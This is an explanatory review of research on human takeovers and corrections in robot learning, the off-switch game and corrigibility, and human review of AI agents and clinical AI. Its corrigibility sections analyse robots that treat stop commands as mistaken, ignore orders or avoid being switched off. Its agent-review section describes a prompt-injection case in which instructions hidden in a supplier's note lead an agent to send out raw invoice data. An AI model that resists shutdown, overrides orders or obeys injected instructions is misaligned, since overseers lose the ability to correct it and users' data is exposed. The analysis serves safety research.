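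The robot doesn't know Q. But if the person follows the Boltzmann model, the difference in Q between two actions equals the difference in the logarithms of the probabilities that the person would choose them. Korkmaz and Bıyık can therefore train one network to predict the person's actions and a second to represent what the person expects of the robot. For continuous movements, the loss is

loss = ½ × (error in predicting whether the person takes over) + ½ × (−log π(person's action))

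The first part applies to every moment and the second only to takeovers. After training, the developer keeps the first network as the robot's policy and discards the second.

In one test, a robot arm had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole with very little clearance. MILE reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three attempts, while the methods that imitate takeovers barely improved. In a separate study with ten participants, MILE predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that no one would take over. The simulation results are weaker evidence for MILE's model of takeovers, because the simulated people followed that same model exactly.

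Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that MILE uses only the current situation, while people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. It also assumes people know roughly what the robot will do. In the delay example, MILE would treat the person's inaction during decisions 41 to 48 as eight separate pieces of evidence that the robot was doing well enough.

### How people decided when to take over

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked such assumptions against takeovers by real people. Eight people with experience of remote-controlling robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task to estimate how good any situation or action was.

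People tended to take over after the robot's recent progress, meaning the change in the estimated value of its situation over several steps, had stalled or reversed. The robot's chosen actions were almost as good just before takeovers as at other times, which suggests that people weren't responding to individual bad actions.

The researchers therefore built a model that makes a takeover more likely when progress over the last *k* steps falls below a threshold. The best fit used nine steps and a threshold of −0.158, so its main trigger is a clear loss of ground, not merely a pause. On data held back from the fitting, it predicted takeovers better than a model based on single bad actions:

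| Model of takeovers | Share of predicted takeovers that happened | Share of actual takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the observed rate | 8% | 8% |
| Single bad actions | 11% | 45% |
| Recent progress | 18% | 61% |

Even the progress model was wrong about most of the takeovers it predicted, which leaves much of what makes people step in unexplained. The model was still useful for comparing algorithms. When the researchers ranked six learning methods using simulated supervisors that followed this model, the order matched the one from experiments with four real people. The other two models gave different orders.

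These findings are a problem for RLIF, because the last decision before a takeover may be no worse than usual, and for MILE, because it relies on the current situation.

### How good the corrections were

Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by how many steps it would leave to the goal compared with the best available action, which scores 1. Actions in complete human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeover actions 3.16, so on average a takeover action left the robot about three times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have. Measured from start to finish, 83 per cent of takeovers made slower progress than a learned reference policy would have, and 30 per cent moved the robot further from success. The scores depend on that policy, which may be unreliable in the unusual positions where people tend to take over.

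The corrections still contained useful information, since the person's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 per cent of them, depending on the participant. People sometimes used a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. Copying both strategies could leave the robot unable to choose between them.

### Using corrections as hints

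The Q-OIL algorithm gives each step of a takeover a small bonus, which encourages the robot to try similar actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this bonus would also reward the mistake that provoked the takeover, so the robot would learn to repeat such mistakes. For example, if the bonus is 0.025 per step, a takeover lasts 20 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the mistake would be credited with about 0.45, almost half the reward of 1 for finishing the task.

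Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates of value:

task value = task reward + γ × next task value

optimistic value = task reward + bonus + γ × next task value

The robot chooses actions by their optimistic value. But both estimates calculate future reward from the task value alone, so the bonus raises the value of the corrected steps and not of the mistake before them. The algorithm also trains the robot to copy the person's actions, with a low weight of about 0.1. As the robot improves and people step in less, a smaller share of its experience carries a bonus, and the task reward increasingly determines what it learns.

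Unlike HG-DAgger and RLIF, Q-OIL needs a signal that the task has succeeded. With that signal, the robot can learn that a correction was poor.

Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 training runs. Q-OIL reached the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions. HG-DAgger learned to some extent but relied too heavily on imperfect corrections, and RLIF failed to learn in the time available. On three tasks with a real robot arm and one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30 per cent less human effort.

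The researchers then used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained policy for a two-armed robot. They compared Q-OIL with a method that combines reinforcement learning with copying corrections but gives no bonus.

| Task | Success without bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Time under human control, without bonus | Time under human control, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25% | 18% |
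| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 24% | 11% |

The bottle result comes from 30 test attempts per method, but the coffee result comes from only ten. With so few attempts, the chance that two equally good robots would differ by at least as much as they did in the coffee test is more than one in ten.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also varied the quality of the corrections in simulation. When the simulated expert never failed, most methods did well and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's advantage was largest with the weakest experts. A developer with an excellent operator may therefore gain little from Q-OIL's added complexity.

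### Pushes the robot can't explain

People can also correct a robot without taking over, by pushing its arm. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) considers an arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot can represent a preference about how close the cup should be to the table, but not about keeping the cup upright. If someone turns the cup upright, they may also change its height a little. A robot that assumes every push expresses a preference it can represent will conclude that the person cares about the height.

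The usual update is

new weight = old weight − α × (feature after push − feature before)

where the feature might be the cup's distance from the table, the weight is the penalty the robot puts on that distance, and α sets the speed of learning. Bobu and colleagues multiply the change by the estimated probability that one of the robot's available goals explains the push. If that probability is near 1, the robot learns as usual, and if it is near 0, the weight hardly changes. The arm still gives way to the push in either case.

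To estimate this probability, they ask how efficient the push was. If the person wanted only to lower the cup, they would have pushed straight down. The robot calculates the smallest push, u*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push, u, and computes

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ is the assumed cost of effort. This is the β of the Boltzmann model, estimated afresh for each correction. If a push has a strength of 5 and the smallest equivalent push is 4.9, the difference in squares is about 1. If a push of only 3 would have been enough, the difference is 16 and β is about 16 times lower. In recorded pushes from 12 people, β was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature the person was correcting. The researchers used these recordings to convert each β into a probability.

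A developer could instead treat unexplained pushes as human noise and choose a low fixed β, but the robot would then learn less from clear corrections too. It would also interpret turning the cup as a clumsy attempt to change its height, so if the person kept turning it, the robot would still gradually learn a false preference. Bobu and colleagues' method leaves the weight almost unchanged when none of the robot's goals fits the push.

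In a study with 12 other participants, people corrected either the cup's height or its angle, and the robot's model included the relevant feature in half the tasks. In those tasks, the new method performed as well as the usual one. When the feature was missing, the new method prevented the robot from learning the wrong preference, though it couldn't teach it the right one. The robot's final movement was significantly closer to the desired one than with the usual method, and participants reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at understanding or completing the task.

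The method can also miss a gap in the robot's list of goals. Bobu and colleagues applied the same idea to full demonstrations and asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, a goal the robot couldn't represent. Some of the demonstrations also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup near the table. They lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once, so individual demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot could represent the goal. Combining all 12 demonstrations recovered the right preference.

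A low β therefore can't show whether the robot lacks a goal or has the wrong model of how people move. More corrections in varied situations would help, because a wrong goal is less likely to explain all of them. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside someone could stop and ask what the correction meant. They also suggest that an assistive robot could ignore corrections it can't explain, but a person who wants the cup upright would then have to turn it every time.

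## Stop commands from a person who may be wrong

The coffee-carrying robot arm gave way to every push, and its estimate of human error affected only what it learned. A system that can choose whether to give way could use the same kind of estimate to conclude that a press of the stop button is a mistake, and keep going.

Almost any goal gives a system some reason to stay switched on, because the system can't achieve much once it is off. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down despite that reason. Some researchers have studied whether uncertainty about what people want is enough to make a system cooperate.

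### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to one decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each value U might have. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, and it has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which yields U.
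- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The person then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the person is rational, in the sense that they allow the action whenever U is positive and stop it whenever U is negative. Writing E for the average over the robot's beliefs, we get

value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)]

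value of the best alternative = max(E[U], 0)

Deferring can't be worse, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 for every possible U, so its average is at least as large as both the average of U and 0. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, deferring is strictly better.

For example, suppose the action has a 95 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 on average. Deferring is worth 9.5 on average, because the person will stop the action in the 5 per cent of cases where it would do harm. The robot needs no separate rule to obey, because a stop command gives it information about what it is trying to achieve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a lightning strike, which would also switch the robot off but would give no information about U.

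### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the example,

value of deferring = 0.95 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.05 × e × 10 = 9.5 − 10e

Acting is still worth 9, so deferring is better only if the person errs less than 5 per cent of the time. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, acting is worth only 4.5. Deferring is then worth 9.5 − 14.5e, where e is the person's error rate, so the limit rises to about 34 per cent. The table gives the highest error rate at which deferring is at least as good as acting.

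| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Bad outcome worth −10 | Bad outcome worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 34% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer only if the person's chance of being right is higher than the robot's confidence in its own choice, much as in the deferral rule for classifiers. So a confident robot has the least reason to defer to a fallible person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain has a reason to defer only to someone who never errs. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler's judgment is poor.

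They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × P(correction)

Here s measures how strongly the person responds to U. It is the average rate at which the chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better. A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random.

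They model the person with the Boltzmann model, under which big mistakes are much rarer than small ones. Someone who lets through an action worth −10 in 5 per cent of cases would practically never let through one worth −100. This assumption is generous, because an operator who doesn't understand a plan may misjudge a disastrous action as easily as a mildly harmful one.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They show that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the person's chance of judging correctly in each case. Deferring beats acting when

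P(bad) × average loss × P(person stops a bad action) > P(good) × average gain × P(person stops a good action)

(One term in their printed theorem contradicts their proof, and this inequality follows the proof.)

In the example with outcomes of +10 and −10, good actions are 19 times as common as bad ones, so needless stops matter far more than missed dangers. If a person catches every bad action but also stops one good action in ten, deferring is worth 8.55, less than acting without asking. If the person never stops a good action but misses half of the bad ones, deferring is worth 9.25, more than acting without asking. Designers would normally want a supervisor to press the button when in doubt, but here a cautious supervisor gives the robot more reason to avoid asking than a careless one does.

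### Learning what the person wants before deciding

In the original game, the robot starts with beliefs about U. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns them from a person's comparisons. For instance, the person says which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto, and the robot estimates the person's tastes from many such answers. It then makes a new recipe, does nothing, or defers to the person. The person makes random mistakes in both the comparisons and the final decision.

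Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty about a fallible person's tastes never does best by deferring to that person. If the robot is uncertain, whether it does best by deferring depends on the numbers. They ran 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred, as the proof predicts. Three methods that kept a range of possible tastes led to decisions similar to one another, even though some were only rough approximations. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't build such systems on models that give no measure of uncertainty. However, they treat any failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which is a strong interpretation because a robot that starts without asking may still stop when told to.

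The robot also has less reason to defer if asking carries a penalty. In the example with outcomes of +10 and −10, deferring to a perfect judge is worth only 0.5 more than acting, so with a penalty of 0.6 the robot acts alone. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when communication carries a penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes.

### When the person can't see what the system sees

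A person can also give the wrong answer without a mistake in reasoning. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that has obtained code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, but only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

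| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without describing the code, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because +3 and −5 average −1, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best policy for both of them therefore has the assistant sometimes bypass the user, even though they have the same goal and the user is perfectly rational.

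If the assistant could tell the user which version the code was for, the user would always decide correctly and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when a system can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. Partial improvements have less predictable effects. The researchers construct cases in which the best policy is for the system to defer less often when the person has more information. In another case, letting the system send one more kind of message changes the best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

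### Whether disobedience pays

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a robot many orders over time. The robot learns from the orders what the person wants, and can either follow each new order or do what it estimates the person would like best. The paper defines the *autonomy advantage* as the average gain from acting on the robot's own estimate instead of always obeying.

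Suppose each order is a choice between two routes, one worth 1 to the person and the other 0, and the person orders the better route 73 per cent of the time. A robot that always obeys gives the person 0.73 on average. A robot that has learned which route is better gives the person 1, an advantage of 0.27, but it disobeys 27 per cent of the orders. If the person orders the better route only 62 per cent of the time, the advantage grows to 0.38, but the robot will need more orders to learn which route is better.

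Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot with a correct model of the person never does worse than an obedient one. They also prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the person never errs. As the robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows orders only when they are the best choice.

A robot with a wrong model can lose more by disobeying than it would have gained if the model were right. If it has settled on the worse route, it earns nothing, which is 0.73 less per order than if it had obeyed. In this example, the robot should therefore rely on its own estimate only if that estimate is more than 73 per cent likely to be right.

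In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and some would have done better to obey every order. Irrelevant extra features were much less harmful. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still gained from its autonomy. Missing features do so much damage partly because the robot can't follow an order unless the order would be the best choice under some goal it can represent. If a robot can represent the height of a coffee cup but not its angle, an order to turn the cup upright may not be the best choice under any such goal. The robot then disregards the orders that could have revealed what its model lacks.

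Milli and colleagues suggest a test for whether a robot's model of a person's preferences is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would have led it to the same action. If they often wouldn't, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the others. The test relies on *maximum likelihood*, which picks the preferences that make the observed orders most probable. A robot using this method follows the first order whenever any preferences it can represent would justify that order, as long as the method doesn't limit the strength of preferences too tightly. It also chooses the same actions if it has the wrong β for the person. The theoretically best robot has neither guarantee, so Milli and colleagues consider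 the simpler method safer. They favour robots that eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but say that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

### Carey's objection

The case for modelling human error is that a system can then make better use of commands, by following the right ones and discounting the slips. The case against is that the same model gives the system grounds for ignoring a command, and is most likely to do so when the system itself is at fault. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes this objection with a simple example. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows.)

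A robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In one robot in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. This robot is uncertain about what the person wants and treats orders as evidence, which is the design the off-switch game supports. But both values it considers possible are higher than the value of the safe option or of being switched off, so no order can change its choice.

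In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and the outcome is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person says. If programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when told to, the person can order the safe option and press the button if the robot starts on the risky one. The average result is then 0.9.

Ordinary overconfidence can have a similar effect. In the example with outcomes of +10 and −100, suppose the action is good 95 per cent of the time but the robot is 99.9 per cent sure of it, and the person errs 2 per cent of the time. After a stop command, a well-calibrated robot would assign a 28 per cent probability to the person being mistaken, while the overconfident robot would assign 95 per cent. The overconfident robot would also act without asking first, because at 99.9 per cent confidence it would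 defer only to someone who erred less than about 1 per cent of the time. Acting alone is worth 4.5 on average, while deferring would have been worth 9.2. A robot with the correct 95 per cent confidence would also make the mistake of acting without asking if it wrongly believed that the person erred 40 per cent of the time.

Carey also criticises the test proposed by Milli and colleagues, because a robot could pass it while representing a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot would pass by predicting the person's orders perfectly, then carry out the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

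*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the theory on different grounds. An AI system might not value learning in the way the off-switch game assumes, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* accepts that misspecification is a real problem but notes that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. That is true, but it also matters whether the stop mechanism fails in the same robots that have a faulty reward model. Suppose 10 per cent of robots have a faulty reward model of the kind Carey describes, and a separate stop mechanism fails independently in 1 per cent. Then only 0.1 per cent of robots are both faulty and impossible to stop. If the decision to stop depends on the reward model, the figure is 10 per cent. Carey therefore proposes a small stop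 module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would still work if the rest of the system contained serious errors.

Each side can accept the other's mathematics, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warn that an overconfident system will be hard to correct. The two sides disagree about how far to rely on the robot's model being right. Carey has the stronger case on stop commands, because people need a stop button most when the model is wrong.

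### Obeying a command without fully believing it

A robot can obey every stop command and still treat it as fallible evidence when it learns. In the example with outcomes of +10 and −10, if the person errs 10 per cent of the time, a stop command lowers the probability that the action was good from 95 to 68 per cent. The robot still stops, but it can use the 68 per cent to decide whether to propose the action again or explain why it seemed worthwhile, and the person decides whether to go ahead. Under the oracle assumption, one mistaken stop command could rule the action out permanently.

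Always obeying this person is worth 8.5 per decision, compared with 9 for acting. If the bad outcome is −100, always obeying is worth 3.55 more per decision than acting. Designers who can't rule out severe outcomes would therefore have good reason to accept the 0.5 loss.

The toddler in the car is not a strong objection to this arrangement. Designers can decide in advance whose commands are binding and what stopping involves, such as pulling over safely instead of braking in the fast lane. The car then has to check only who gave the command, not whether it was wise.

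A harder problem is that a binding command governs only what the robot does after someone gives the command. If the robot calculates that the stop button lowers its expected reward by 0.5 per decision, it has a reason to prefer situations in which nobody can press the button. In Carey's example, hard-coded shutdown stops helping if the faulty robot can avoid situations in which someone could press it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a working robot would then shut down too and achieve nothing.

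A more careful proposal is *indifference*, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes as changing the reward so that the system has no preference between options such as shutting down and carrying on. Carey tests a simple version, in which shutting down gives the robot the reward it would have expected from continuing once it had reached a point where someone could stop it. This works if avoiding the button lowers the robot's reward even slightly, but fails if avoiding it raises the reward even slightly. *The Shutdown Problem* proves more generally that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when this requires a sacrifice, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

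*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving the robot several rewards in strict order of priority. The robot compares its options by the safety rewards first and the task reward last, so no amount of success at the task can make up for resisting shutdown. The paper also proves that no single reward of the usual kind can meet all the standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment it considers. Someone still has to specify the safety rewards correctly, but that may be easier than specifying everything people want.

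Designers can separately choose how much the robot should learn from a stop command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a method by Orseau and Armstrong in which interruptions force the robot to behave differently but, under certain conditions, don't affect what it eventually learns. This prevents mistaken stops from distorting what the robot learns, but it also discards the information in correct stops.

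### Keeping the robot unsure

Designers could instead cap the robot's confidence, for instance at 95 per cent. If one possible outcome were worth −100, the robot would then defer to anyone who errs less than about 34 per cent of the time.

The floor makes results worse on average when the robot's confidence is justified. If an action really is good 99.9 per cent of the time and the person errs 4 per cent of the time, acting is worth 9.89 and deferring 9.59, so the floor loses 0.30 per decision, mostly through needless stops. But if the action is good only 95 per cent of the time, the floor gains 4.42. The floor is therefore worth having if there is more than about a 6 per cent chance that the robot's confidence is misplaced in this way. If the only possible outcomes were +10 and −10, the same floor would lose 0.39 when the confidence was justified and gain just 0.10 when it wasn't.

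In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave the robots more reason to defer but made them less useful to the person, and this loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also describes a tradeoff between performance and confidence that people will be able to shut the system down.

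A floor on the robot's uncertainty also can't repair a faulty set of possibilities. Carey's robot with the sign error could be as unsure as possible between 2 and 54 and still choose the risky option. The floor doesn't correct an exaggerated estimate of human error either. Designers could cap that estimate too, and a cap of zero would restore the oracle assumption for stop commands.

### Asking for confirmation

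The robot could also check a stop command by asking whether the person meant it, and stay still until they answer. Suppose the person errs 10 per cent of the time, independently each time, and the robot abandons an action only if the person confirms the stop. The share of good actions abandoned falls from 10 to 1 per cent, because the person must now make two mistakes. But the share of bad actions that go ahead rises from 10 to 19 per cent, because the person can now fail either to give the stop command or to confirm it.

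With outcomes of +10 and −10, confirming each stop raises the value of deferring from 8.5 to 9.3. This is above the 9 for acting, so the robot once again has a reason to defer. But if the bad outcome is worse than about −190, the additional missed dangers outweigh the benefit, and the robot does better to double-check permission than to double-check a stop. With a bad outcome of −1,000, deferring is worth about 3.6 if the robot asks once, −0.1 if it confirms every stop, and 7.2 if it needs permission twice before going ahead.

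Asking again is less useful if the person holds a false belief, and it may lead someone who was right to back down. A second question helps more if it comes with information the person lacked. The user in the file-deletion example can only guess how to answer "Run the code?", but can answer correctly every time if the assistant adds that the code works only on version 1.0.

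## Human review as a safeguard that can fail

People sometimes approve things they should refuse, even when they have the right information, and developers who rely on their approval need to know how often this happens. AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, changing files or sending messages, often ask a person for approval before they act. Hospitals likewise expect clinicians to catch diagnostic systems' errors. The protection this review gives depends on the *miss rate*, the share of harmful or wrong outputs that a reviewer lets through.

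### What misses and false stops add up to

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A reviewer with a miss rate of 0.3 lets 6 of the harmful actions through. An assessor who makes the oracle assumption, that the reviewer never errs, will expect none to get through however dangerous the agent is, and so will see no benefit in making the agent safer.

Reviewers also refuse harmless actions. If this reviewer refuses 5 per cent of the 980 harmless actions, that is 49 mistaken refusals. The reviewer also correctly refuses 14 harmful actions, so only 14 of the 63 refusals, or 22 per cent, are justified.

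Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates can also refuse any action. If the two err independently, the number of harmful actions they let through falls from 6 to 20 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8, but false stops rise from 49 to about 96. That is about 11 more false stops for each additional harmful action prevented. The second reviewer is well worth adding if the harmful action would delete a company's database, but probably not if it would send a badly worded email.

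### When two reviewers miss the same thing

The figure of 1.8 depends on independence. Engineers met this problem long before AI agents existed, in *human reliability analysis*, which estimates how often the operators of nuclear plants and other hazardous systems make mistakes. One of its most widely used methods is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook. If k is the probability of an error when nothing has gone wrong before, THERP raises it after an earlier error to

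P(second error | first error) = a + (1 − a) × k

where a is the degree of dependence. At 0 the errors are independent, and at 1 the second error is certain. The handbook gives separate formulas for low, moderate and high dependence: (1 + 19k) / 20, (1 + 6k) / 7 and (1 + k) / 2. These correspond to an a of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2. The table applies them to two reviewers who each have a miss rate of 0.3.

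| Dependence | a | Second reviewer's miss rate after a first miss | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| Low | 5% | 0.335 | 2.0 |
| Moderate | 14% | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| High | 50% | 0.65 | 3.9 |
| Complete | 100% | 1.00 | 6.0 |

The formulas look more exact than they are. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the values of a had no documented basis and that the handbook recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. They estimated a from students starting up a simulated reactor and got values between 20 and 100 per cent for eight pairs of actions. Each value rests on only one or two occasions when both actions failed. A typical pair is probably less dependent, because every pair they list failed together at least once.

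Two reviewers can be dependent without ever speaking to each other, because some harmful actions are harder to spot than others. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of the ten obvious ones and 50 per cent of the ten subtle ones. Their average miss rate is still 0.3, and on any one action they err independently. But together they let through 10 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.6 harmful actions, more than under THERP's moderate dependence. If both reviewers find the same actions hard, then

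share that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across actions

A person and a model that make errors on the same cases cause the same problem.

A newer model from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, accounts for how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. In a review, one such change would be that the second reviewer can see the first reviewer's approval.

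### Automation bias

A reviewer's miss rate also depends on what they see before they judge. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

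Studies of pathologists report much lower figures, partly because they divide by all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Judging a safeguard requires the share of the AI's errors that get through. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial, only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2 per cent) met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. However, the AI was wrong in only 120 observations. If all 12 were among these, as the definition implies, a wrong answer misled the pathologist 10 per cent of the time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong AI advice overturned an expert's correct estimate of the share of tumour cells in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The rate must be higher among assessments with wrong advice, since the 560 also include those where the advice was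 right.

AI advice can make people more accurate overall while making them worse at catching the AI's errors. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested people who interpret X-rays. Correct AI feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time, average accuracy would rise by about 11.6 points, but it would still fall on the cases the AI got wrong, which are the ones human review is supposed to catch.

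Distrust doesn't reliably stop people from accepting wrong AI recommendations. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind. Explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Because results differ so much between professions and tasks, a hospital can't safely assume that its own reviewers will miss errors at the rate found in another study.

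### Reviewing what an agent does

People who supervise agents can also be misled by a request that looks harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

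Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to each decide on 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays. The last two columns of the table show the resulting rates applied to the example of 1,000 actions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time | Harmful actions let through | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s | 11.0 | 82 |
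| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s | 8.7 | 98 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s | 6.5 | 123 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s | 4.8 | 139 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence also seemed to help, but the difference from the full log was small enough to be due to chance. Compared with the short description, the best display would prevent about 6 more harmful actions in the example and cause 57 more false stops. Reviewing would also take one person about nine hours instead of four and a half, based on the median times.

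Reviewers have similar trouble with finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied tests didn't detect. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they had rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence of whether they had fixed the defect, since they spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

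Speed is not evidence that a review is safe, though a display that speeds up review doesn't necessarily make it worse. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions a web-browsing agent had made. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the display that the agent was right.

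### Rare targets, fatigue and time pressure

Errors were common in most of these experiments, because researchers need enough of them to count, so the measured miss rates probably understate those in ordinary use. When harmful actions are rare, a reviewer has good reason to approve a larger share of them. Suppose a warning sign appears in 70 per cent of harmful actions and 5 per cent of harmless ones. If half of all actions are harmful, an action with the sign has a 93 per cent chance of being harmful. If only 2 per cent are harmful, the chance is 22 per cent. A reviewer who refuses an action only when it is more likely harmful than not would catch 70 per cent of the harmful actions in the first case and none in the second. Visual search experiments also show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

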